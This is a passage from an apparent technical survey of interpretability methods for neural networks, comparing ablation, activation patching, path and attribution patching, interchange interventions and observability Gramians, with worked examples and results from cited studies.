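provided that the total curvature is positive. The first part is a mean that gives more weight to inputs on which the loss curves sharply, and the second corrects for the slope. When the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean. The approximation relies on the loss near h(x), so it may be poor when the constant is far away.

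Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed setting an ablated unit to its most common value. They suggested that a neuron has a default value when it detects nothing relevant, and that moving it away from that value adds noise. Their method, *peak ablation*, sorts a neuron's values into narrow bins and uses the centre of the fullest one. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. Replacing the neurons' values with activations from random text gave at most 27.0 per cent. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable. In another language model, RoBERTa, zeros did better than peaks when 90 per cent of the neurons were ablated.

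### The objection about unusual values

Critics of ablation object that it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so the measured effect is weak evidence of how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines an internal state as *divergent* if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of the relevant class produce. Some divergence is harmless, but it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only under the intervention.

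A small example shows how this can mislead. Let h be −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and let

y = c + max(0, 1 − |h|).

The second term is 0 in every normal run, so the output is always c. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set h to 0, which raises the output by 1 and makes the unit look influential. Resample and optimal ablation correctly show no effect.

Those two methods can fail as well, because a normal value for one unit may be abnormal in combination with the values of the others. Suppose a second unit k always equals h, and y = c + |h − k|, so the output is again always c. Replacing h with any constant between −1 and 1 changes the output by 1 on average, and so does resampling h. Constants outside this range change it by more.

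Li and Janson reply that almost no intervention on an internal unit could meet the standard this objection sets. A neuron's value can usually be calculated almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that no input would produce. They consider this harmless if later calculations process the new value like the old one. Even a normal value can make the network respond to the wrong input.

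Many researchers compare the ablation with a control that ablates a random part of the network of the same size. If the damage came merely from disturbing the network, the control should do similar harm. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* used random heads as the control. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model tracks line length, zeroes the few directions in a layer that represent the character count and compares the effect with zeroing the same number of random directions. This control is useful but imperfect, because it may disturb the layer less than the ablation does. Zeroing directions along which a layer's values vary a great deal usually moves the layer further from its normal state, and the random directions may vary less than the ablated ones.

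Researchers also commonly repeat the experiment with another replacement value. In the Llama experiment, mean ablation lowered performance on the mathematics problems by 36 per cent, close to the 41 per cent from zero ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that switching from zero to mean ablation in GPT-2 small left the same group of units at the top of the ranking on a factual recall task. But the choice of replacement value can affect some measurements much more than others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied zero, mean and resample replacement to the same transformer. Its measure of whether the selected components were necessary varied only between 74 and 81 per cent. Keeping those components and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. The objection is probably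 more serious for this kind of test, since most of the network runs on replacement values.

Researchers can also measure how much an intervention changes a network's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three interventions other than ablation on the model Gemma 3. The altered vectors had between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, while natural variation between runs covered 0.90 to 1.11. Their directions also barely changed, with cosine similarity above 0.99. The vectors changed by similar amounts at different positions in the text, but the effect appeared at only one, so a general disturbance cannot easily explain it. But length and direction are crude measures, so a vector could pass both checks and still activate a hidden pathway.

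A more drastic solution is to train the network to tolerate missing units. *Dropout* does this by setting random units to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then accurately measure the effect of deleting a unit. But retraining produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain, and the new network is more likely to spread the same work over many units.

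Some researchers instead limit what they claim. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot test. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads to be present, not as an estimate of what they do in normal operation.

Researchers can also make the test for *lack* of influence stricter. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which divides a network's weights into small components, counts a component as unimportant on an input only to the extent that it can be reduced without changing the output. Removing fully unimportant components, wholly or partly and in any combination, should therefore not change the output. There are too many combinations to try, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests random ones as well as ones that an optimizer has chosen to damage the output as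 much as possible. If a component passes these tests, its apparent unimportance is probably not due to one lucky replacement value. However, a component may fail only because the optimizer found a state that the network would never reach by itself.

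## Influence as the effect of swapping in a value from another run: activation patching

Activation patching replaces a unit's value with one from a run on another input, so the unit really does take the new value on some input, which may not be true of zero or a mean. Resample ablation also uses a value from another run, but it chooses the other input at random and so changes everything the unit conveys at once. In activation patching, the researcher usually picks an input that differs from the original in one respect, so any change in the output must come from that difference.

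*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". A unit involved in this answer might carry the identity of the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence states a location. Ablating the unit would remove whichever of these it carries, so a failure wouldn't show which one mattered. Activation patching can change one at a time. Swapping in the unit's value from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and swapping in its value from a run on an Italian translation of the original prompt changes only the language. If the first swap moves the answer towards "Paris" and the second doesn't change it, the unit influences the output by carrying information about the landmark.

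### The three runs

The input that produces the behaviour of interest is the *clean* prompt, and the other is the *corrupted* prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment with three runs. With x for the clean prompt and x′ for the corrupted one, they are:

1. Clean run: the network processes x ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), and the researcher saves h(x).
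2. Corrupted run: the network processes x′ ("The Colosseum is in"), and the researcher records the output, g(x′, h(x′)).
3. Patched run: the network processes x′ again with the unit set to h(x), which gives g(x′, h(x)).

If the answer is "Rome" in the corrupted run but "Paris" in the patched run, the unit's clean value was enough to restore the clean answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other unit of interest.

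This version is called *denoising*. In *noising*, the network instead processes the clean prompt with the unit set to h(x′), and the researcher checks whether the clean behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. In the running example, let (1, 1, 0) be the clean input and (0, 1, 0) the corrupted one. The unit is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so denoising raises the output from 0 to 1 and noising lowers it from 1 to 0. The two tests agree here, but they can disagree when units are redundant or depend on each other.

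A patch that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the unit lacks the relevant information, because the unit may carry it and have no effect until another unit changes too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, nevertheless takes an unchanged output to mean that the information lies elsewhere.

### How much of the behaviour comes back

Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of a patch by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs. In terms of the downstream function, the normalized recovery is

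R = [M(g(x′, h(x))) − M(g(x′, h(x′)))] / [M(g(x, h(x))) − M(g(x′, h(x′)))].

R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result completely. It can also be negative or greater than 1. The following logits are invented.

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Patched | 5 | 6 | −1 |

If M is the difference between the two logits, then R = (−1 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.4. Patching the unit recovers 40 per cent of the difference between the runs, even though the model still answers "Rome". If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 99.3 per cent in the clean run, 0.7 per cent in the corrupted run and 26.9 per cent in the patched run. If M were the probability of "Paris" instead, R would be 0.27.

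A patch can also raise R by damaging the model. If the two prompts have equal and opposite logit differences, a patch that damages the model enough to make both logits equal gives an R of 0.5. Nanda warns about this in *Attribution Patching*. Looking at the individual logits helps to detect it. In the example, "Paris" gained 3 logits and "Rome" lost 1, so most of the recovery came from the rise in the correct answer's logit.

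### Patching in the running example

When a unit has only two values, a patch changes the output on x exactly when the unit is observable on x and has different values in the two runs:

D(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ h(x′).

Suppose we draw both inputs uniformly and independently. In the running example, h is observable when c = 0, which has probability 1/2. The two runs give h different values with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Since h does not depend on c, the patch changes the output with probability 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. This equals the loss gap for resample ablation, which is the same intervention.

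Matched pairs give different results. If x and x′ differ only in a, the unit's value changes when b is 1, so the patch changes the output with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If they differ only in c, the unit's value never changes, so the probability is 0. This correctly shows that c does not affect the output through h, but it does not mean that h has no influence.

### Indirect effects

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease being treated. Measuring this indirect effect requires knowing how patients would fare without the drug if they took as much aspirin as they would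 have taken with it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but we can run a neural network on any number of versions of the same input.

Vig and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through a neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave that component the value it took after "man". Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal methods in interpretability.

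The denominator of R is the total effect of changing the prompt, and the numerator is the indirect effect through the unit. R is therefore the unit's share of the total effect, although the shares of different units need not add up to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that names for the indirect effect vary. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" corresponds to denoising, but VanderWeele calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for what noising measures, so two papers that report a natural indirect effect may have measured different quantities.

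### Interchange interventions

Researchers in causal abstraction use the same swap to test a hypothesis about how a network computes its answers. They write the hypothesis as a small algorithm and state which unit holds each variable. An *interchange intervention* then sets one variable in the algorithm, and the matching unit in the network, to the values they take on a second input. If the hypothesis is right, the algorithm and the network will still give the same output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

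The earlier network that adds i, j and k holds i + j in its first hidden unit. Suppose someone claims that the network then adds k to this value to get its output. If we run the claimed algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but take i + j from (4, 5, 6), it returns 9 + 3 = 12. When we make the same swap in the network, it still returns 6 because its output ignores the first unit, so the claim is false. An interchange intervention is also a stricter test than requiring a high recovery score, because the output has to reach the value that the hypothesis predicts.

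A variable may not correspond to any single neuron. *Distributed alignment search* looks for it in combinations of neurons instead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the replacement as

W⁻¹[(I − P)W h(x′) + P W h(x)],

where h now stands for all the values in a layer. The matrix W converts these values to new coordinates, P selects the coordinates to take from the other run, I is the identity matrix, and W⁻¹ converts the result back. Training adjusts W until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a unit chosen in advance, since the training has searched for a swap that works.

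### Path patching

Patching a unit changes what every later part of the network receives from it, whereas *path patching* changes only what one chosen part receives. Suppose a network's first layer computes 2x and adds it to the input, giving A = 2x + x. The second layer computes 10A, and the output is 10A + A. On x = 1, A is 3 and the output is 33. On x = 2, the first layer computes 4. Patching this 4 into the run on x = 1 changes A to 4 + 1 = 5 and raises the output by 22, to 55. If only the second layer receives the new value of A, the output is 50 + 3 = 53. If only the direct route to the output receives it, the output is 30 + 5 = 35. The route through the second layer therefore accounts for 20 of the 22-point increase.

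Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. They keep the original input on the paths they hypothesize are important and put another input on the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

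They used this to test a well-known explanation of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies a value from the positions that match. In the simplest explanation, the query and the value depend only on the tokens at their own positions, while an earlier head supplies the key by recording the preceding token.

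Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims in a two-layer transformer on ordinary web text. They scored each claim on a scale where 100 per cent means the predictions stay the same and 0 per cent means the claim does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant. The claim about values scored 64.1 per cent, the one about queries 48.7 per cent and the one about keys 53.3 per cent. All three together scored only 28.2 per cent, so the simple explanation missed most of what these heads contributed, and the researchers then refined it.

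### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit, which becomes expensive in large models. Nanda proposed *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect from the slope of the metric:

M(g(x′, h(x))) − M(g(x′, h(x′))) ≈ (h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂M/∂v,

with the slope taken at v = h(x′). If a unit holds several numbers, we multiply each difference by its own slope and add up the results. The formula multiplies the slope that Leino and colleagues use as a measure of influence by the size of the swap. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which calculates all the slopes together, are enough to estimate the effect of every unit. For all attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching.

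The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between the two values, and it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose M = max(0, v − 1), where v is the unit's value, and v is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching in the clean value raises M by 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the approximation good for attention heads and most layer outputs. It was poor for the first MLP block and for the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The approximation works best for small changes, and swapping the residual stream is a large one. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates to check with exact patching. This check will catch units that the estimate ranked too high, but it may miss units ranked too low.

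### Corruption and metrics in Zhang and Nanda's experiments

In 2023, researchers had no agreed way to corrupt a prompt or measure the effect of a patch. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods of corrupting prompts. *Gaussian noise* adds random numbers to the vectors that represent the key words. *Symmetric token replacement* swaps those words for similar ones, so the result is still an ordinary prompt. Their experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

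In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier researchers, using noise, had concluded that MLP layers in the early middle of the network retrieve the facts. Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with token replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. Restoring layers jointly also exaggerated the peak. With noise and probability as the metric, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

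Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason for the difference between noise and token replacement in the recipient task, where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. The model's "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, their attention to the recipient averaged 0.58. With noise, the heads divided their attention between the recipient (0.26) and the giver (0.21). When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the name movers, they recovered all of the logit difference after token replacement (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the later heads as well as removing information about the names. They call this evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

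The metric also affected where the influence appeared to lie. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of MLP layers at the subject's last token by their effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Probability can also hide heads that work against the correct answer. After token replacement in the recipient task, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. One head known to be harmful scored −0.022, so this test missed it. Logit difference has no such floor, and it did detect the head. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended token replacement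 and logit difference.

Later researchers largely kept these recommendations but qualified them. Heimersheim and Nanda report that few people still used Gaussian noise by 2024. They also prefer logit difference, but advise comparing several metrics because any patch that damages the model can improve the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that noising, the direction Zhang and Nanda did not test, has since become the default for measuring importance. Benchmarks have also begun to standardize the prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that assigned a fixed counterfactual to every input so that all entrants used the same comparison.

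### Results for particular pairs

Every patching result depends on the pairs of prompts used. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find units that distinguish the two politicians. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, it will miss units that cause the model to answer with a country, because these behave the same way on both prompts.

The choice of corruption can change which units look important even within one task. In the recipient task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared a corruption that exchanges the two names with one that uses three unrelated names. The known circuit has 26 heads, including four induction heads. When they exchanged the names, none of these four ranked in the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of them ranked second. Exchanging the names leaves one name repeated in the corrupted prompt, while using three unrelated names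 removes the repetition, so the second comparison can reveal heads that help to detect it.

Patching between closely matched prompts isolates the effect of their difference, but it does not show the influence of what they share. Researchers can partly make up for this by using several kinds of pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow differences when looking for relevant units and a wide range of prompts when testing a finished circuit. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts tested, and an average over them may conceal large variation.

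### Values that do not fit their new context

A patched value is normal for the unit but may not fit the rest of the run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this mismatch is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One input puts them at the right edge of the disc and another puts them at the top. If we take the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second, the result lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, if we try enough pairs.

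Swapping a transformer's entire residual stream at every position in one layer would avoid the mismatch. But the patched run would reproduce the other run's output, so we would learn nothing about individual units.

Some software checks for patched values that are far from the unit's usual values. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, flags a value if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is greater than 2. This distance accounts for the usual spread in each direction. The threshold is too low for a unit that holds many numbers, because the squared distance of natural values is on average equal to the number of dimensions. For a unit with 64 numbers, the typical distance is therefore about 8.

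Even a better threshold might miss the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. This let them identify interventions that gave the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway. On a task about pronouns, two measures of distance from natural values were worse than guessing at detecting these interventions, because the interventions tended to produce values closer to natural ones.

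Distributed alignment search was especially vulnerable to hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with such pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways.

They also developed a test that holds later neurons within the ranges seen in natural runs and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside these ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only for a version of distributed alignment search designed to avoid the direction carrying the real signal. Ordinary patches may therefore rarely succeed by pushing later neurons outside their normal ranges, although the test can miss cases in which every neuron stays within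 its range but their combination is abnormal.

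## Which value should replace the unit's own

Observability, ablation and patching differ in the value they substitute for the unit's own. When the unit can take only two values, one short formula gives the result of all three methods, so we can see exactly how much of their disagreement comes from the replacement value.

### One formula for two-valued units

Suppose h can only be 0 or 1, and an intervention sets it to v on the input x. If v equals h(x), nothing changes. Otherwise v must be the opposite value, so the output changes exactly when the Boolean difference D(x) is 1. The output therefore changes on x if and only if

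D(x) AND (v XOR h(x)) = 1.

Let O be the observability set, the inputs on which D(x) is 1. Substituting each replacement value into the formula gives its change set.

| Intervention | Replacement value | Inputs on which the output changes | Share in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the unit | NOT h(x) | all of O | 4/8 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | those in O where h = 1 | 1/8 |
| Forcing the unit to 1 | 1 | those in O where h = 0 | 3/8 |
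| Patching from x′ | h(x′) | those in O where h(x) ≠ h(x′) | 1/8 or 3/8 |

The shares for zero ablation and for forcing the unit to 1 add up to the share for flipping it, 1/8 + 3/8 = 4/8. Patching from a fixed x′ has the same effect as setting the unit to one of these two constants, because h(x′) is either 0 or 1. If x′ is random, the average share is the 3/16 found earlier.

The rows for the two constants are the tests for stuck-at faults, and the row for patching treats h(x′) as the stuck value.

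For each input in O, exactly one of the two constants changes the output, so at least one constant must change it on at least half of O. Forcing the unit only to 0 could find all of O, none of it or anything in between. Testing both 0 and 1 finds the whole set.

### Units that never vary

The formula also shows that a unit can be observable even when ablation and patching find no effect. Suppose a circuit contains h = a AND NOT a, which is always 0, and outputs h OR c. Flipping h changes the output whenever c is 0, so h is observable on half of all inputs. Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace 0 with 0, and so does patching, because h is 0 in every run.

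Observability measures a unit's potential influence, which is what would happen if the unit had the other value, whether or not any input gives it that value. Zero ablation and patching can have an effect only when the unit's value also differs from its replacement. For example, a unit in a language model that responds only to a rare phrase may be 0 on every test prompt. Zero ablation then changes nothing, so the result doesn't show whether the output depends on the unit when it is active.

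The same problem arises in reversible circuits. Each stage of a reversible circuit maps different inputs to different outputs, so a change to any wire always reaches the circuit's output, and every wire is observable on every input. *Fault Testing for Reversible Circuits* nevertheless proves that a set of test inputs can detect all single stuck-at faults only if it sets every wire to both 0 and 1. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could check that a unit varies on the test data before concluding that it has no influence.

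Forcing a value that never occurs can still help find failures, even if it does not reproduce any real one. *On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification* (2020) notes that stuck-at faults no longer simulate actual defects in current technology, but that engineers still value tests generated from these faults because they probe unusual behaviour. The same reasoning could justify using an unnatural ablation to search for failures, but not to describe normal operation.

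### Mean ablation and the hidden threshold

Mean ablation gives a two-valued unit a value it never takes. In the running example the mean is 1/4, and the effect of substituting it depends on how the OR gate is implemented.

The gate can add v and c and output 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, which could be 0.5 or 0.2. Either threshold computes OR correctly when v and c are each 0 or 1, because the sum is then 0, 1 or 2. Mean ablation sets v to 1/4, so when c = 0 the sum is below 0.5 but above 0.2. Mean ablation therefore has the same effect as zero ablation if the threshold is 0.5, and as setting v to 1 if it is 0.2.

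| Replacement | Output changes, threshold 0.5 | Output changes, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| One | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Mean, 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Value from a random input | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Opposite value | 4/8 | 4/8 |

The two designs give the same output on every input, so the difference between 1/8 and 3/8 cannot reflect anything that happens in normal operation. Training would not remove the difference either, because any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives the same outputs and therefore the same loss.

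The threshold is a real property of the network and determines, for example, how much noise the gate can tolerate. When c is 0 and h is 0, noise of 0.3 on the unit would cause an error in the second design but not in the first. Intermediate values are therefore worth studying if noise is the concern, but this does not make the result a measure of how much the circuit relies on h to distinguish its inputs. Optimal ablation avoids the problem here, because the best constant in either design lies below the threshold and gives 1/8.

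### Units with a range of values

For a neuron that can hold any real number, observability needs a new definition. There are at least three candidates.

The definition closest to the Boolean difference uses a set V of allowed values. The unit is observable on x if some v in V makes g(x, v) differ from g(x, h(x)). With V = {0, 1}, this is the original definition. If the output is a number, we can also record the largest change that any value in V produces. V has to be limited, for example to the values the unit takes on a large dataset, because otherwise nearly every connected unit will count as observable.

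The second candidate is the slope of the output with respect to the unit, taken at the unit's current value, which is the measure Leino and colleagues use. The third is the effect on the output of replacing that value with a single other value, as in ablation or patching.

These can disagree completely when the output *saturates*, meaning that it barely responds to further changes in the unit. Let the output be 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose h is 0 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, so the output is 0.5 on the first half and 0.998 on the second.

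| Measure | Inputs with h = 0 | Inputs with h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the current value | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Change with zero as the replacement | 0 | 0.498 |
| Change with the mean, 3, as the replacement | 0.453 | 0.045 |
| Change with the other natural value | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Largest change for v between 0 and 6 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The unit matters about a hundred times more at h = 0 than at h = 6 if we measure its influence by the slope, but it matters only at h = 6 if we use zero ablation. Swapping in the other natural value gives the same result on both kinds of input, and so does searching the range from 0 to 6 for the largest change. If we allowed only values between 5 and 7, the largest change at h = 6 would be just 0.004, so the choice of range can matter as much as the choice of a single replacement.

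These calculations are all correct. The slope describes the effect of a tiny change in the unit's value, while the effect of a finite replacement is the slope added up over the distance between the two values. Attribution patching can fail for the same reason.

### The observability Gramian

Control engineers summarize how strongly internal states affect outputs with a matrix called the *observability Gramian*. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, adapts it to neural networks. For a chosen input, let C be a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each hidden unit, containing the slope of that output with respect to that unit. The Gramian is

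W = CᵀC.

The diagonal entry for a unit is its squared slope, summed over the outputs. The other entries are products of two units' slopes, summed in the same way, and show whether small changes in the two units would reinforce or cancel each other. If d lists a small change in each unit, then dᵀWd is approximately the squared change in the output. When this is zero, the change has no first-order effect on the output, which is the link to observability in control theory.

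Moon's first example is a network with one input, two layers of two hidden units each, and one output. Judging by the published figures, each unit turns its weighted sum z into z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), although Moon calls the activation SwiGLU. For an input of 0.5, Moon reports diagonal entries of 0, 0, 0.474 and 0.192. The first-layer entries are zero because C includes only the direct connections from the last hidden layer to the output.

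Those units do influence the output once we recompute the second layer, as the downstream function requires. Moon gives all the weights, so we can calculate the missing slopes and compare them with zero ablation.

| Unit | Value | Moon's diagonal entry | Squared slope with later units recomputed | Change in output under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
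| Layer 1, unit 2 | −0.024 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.009 |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.211 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.132 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | −0.032 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.014 |

In the first layer, the output is more sensitive to unit 2 than to unit 1. But zeroing unit 1 changes the output eight times as much as zeroing unit 2, because unit 2 is already close to zero.

Moon also combines the Gramian with a *controllability Gramian*, whose diagonal entries measure how strongly the input moves each unit. The combined importance score is highest for the first unit of the first layer, at 0.191. However, when a network has one input and one output, this ranking depends only on how strongly the input moves each unit, so the score cannot be used to rank units by their influence on the output.

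The second example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and two outputs. It uses GELU, another smooth activation function. Moon reports that the entries for the second hidden layer are 0.385, 0.082 and 0.172 on the input (0.3, −0.2), and that they fall to 0.140, 0.030 and 0.050 on (−2, −2), where many units saturate. The published weights reproduce the first three values, but on (−2, −2) they give about 0.354, 0.060 and 0.300, so the third entry rises.

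Saturation in this network occurs mainly in the first hidden layer, and it greatly reduces how much the input moves the units. The first unit's controllability entry falls from 0.470 to about 0.002, rather than to the 0.110 that Moon reports. But the outputs are not saturated and still respond to changes in the second layer. A unit that the input can barely move may therefore have a large observability score, like the unit that never varied in the logic circuit.

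### Sensitivity and variation together

Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, separate these two conditions. They compute the observability Gramian for every hidden layer, with all later layers recomputed, and average it over inputs. They also compute the covariance matrix of each layer's values, which shows how much the values vary in each direction and which of them vary together. A third, "balanced" matrix combines the two. For a single unit, it reduces to

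(variance of the unit) × (average squared slope of the output).

A unit that never varies has a variance of zero and so a balanced score of zero, however sensitive the output is to it.

For each matrix, Hamadouche and Hussain counted how many directions (weighted combinations of neurons) they needed to cover 99.99 per cent of its total. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 1,024 hidden dimensions (four layers of 256 neurons), the counts were 998 for variation, 661 for observability and 277 for both together. For an image classifier with 4,608 hidden dimensions, the counts were 4,319, 2,199 and 1,339.

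Hamadouche and Hussain then kept only the balanced directions in the original networks and held every other direction at its mean, which amounts to mean ablation. Accuracy fell from 96.60 to 96.00 per cent on digits and from 54.45 to 53.71 per cent on the other images. This is reasonable evidence that the discarded directions contributed little to accuracy on those images. They also trained new, smaller networks with as many neurons per layer as there were balanced directions. These networks scored 95.45 and 54.44 per cent, but they are weak evidence about the original networks' units because they were retrained.

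The method still relies on slopes. If a unit switches between 0 and 20 and the output follows the S-shaped curve above, the slope is 0.25 at one value and almost 0 at the other. The balanced score would treat the output as a straight line with an intermediate slope. Hamadouche and Hussain acknowledge that the number of directions depends on the data and that they have no worst-case bound on the error.

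### When the output is a straight line

The balanced score also explains some of the differences between ablation methods. Suppose the output changes in a straight line with the unit, although the slope may vary between inputs, and that this slope is independent of the unit's value. Let m be the unit's mean, s² its variance and b the average squared slope. The average squared effects are then

- b(s² + m²) for zero ablation,
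- bs² for mean ablation,
- 2bs² for a value from a random input.

Compared with mean ablation, zero ablation adds a term for the unit's average level. A random swap doubles the effect of the unit's variation because both the original value and its replacement vary. The smoothed OR gate, v + c − vc, satisfies these conditions with m = 1/4, s² = 3/16 and b = 1/2. The formulas give 1/8 for zero ablation, 3/32 for mean ablation and 3/16 for a random swap, as before.

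A swap therefore has a larger average effect than zero ablation exactly when s² is greater than m². For such a unit, which effect is larger depends only on the unit's values, so comparing them adds no information about how the rest of the network uses those values.

### Interchange-Sobol: content and support

*Beyond Importance* uses the same comparison to separate two reasons why a component of a transformer may matter. The component may carry content specific to the prompt, in which case replacing its value with one from another prompt should do harm. Or later calculations may need the component for support, in which case removing it should do more harm than replacing its value with one from another prompt.

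The method, called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, takes M to be the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. It replaces a component's output at the last token of the prompt, either with zero or with the same component's output on a donor prompt. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar in M and in how much each layer contributes to the answer. Each intervention gets the score

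S = (average squared change in M) / (2 × variance of M across unaltered prompts).

If the donors are random and the components vary independently, the score for swaps is the component's total Sobol index, a standard measure of how much of an output's variance involves a given input. This index cannot exceed 1, so *Beyond Importance* treats a higher score as a warning that the intervention has pushed the network into an abnormal state. The main result is the difference δ = S(swap) − S(zero). A positive δ suggests content, and a negative δ suggests support.

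The experiments covered GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 500 pairs of prompts for each task. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block had a swap score of 0.181 and a δ of 0.103. In one example, replacing the block's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. On the task of naming a recipient, the same block had a δ of −0.122, while the tenth attention layer had one of 0.446. Whether a component counts as content or support therefore depends on the task.

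Further swaps indicated what kind of content the components carry. A factual prompt has a subject, such as a company, and a relation, such as who owns it.

| Donor prompt | Swap score, first MLP block | Swap score, tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
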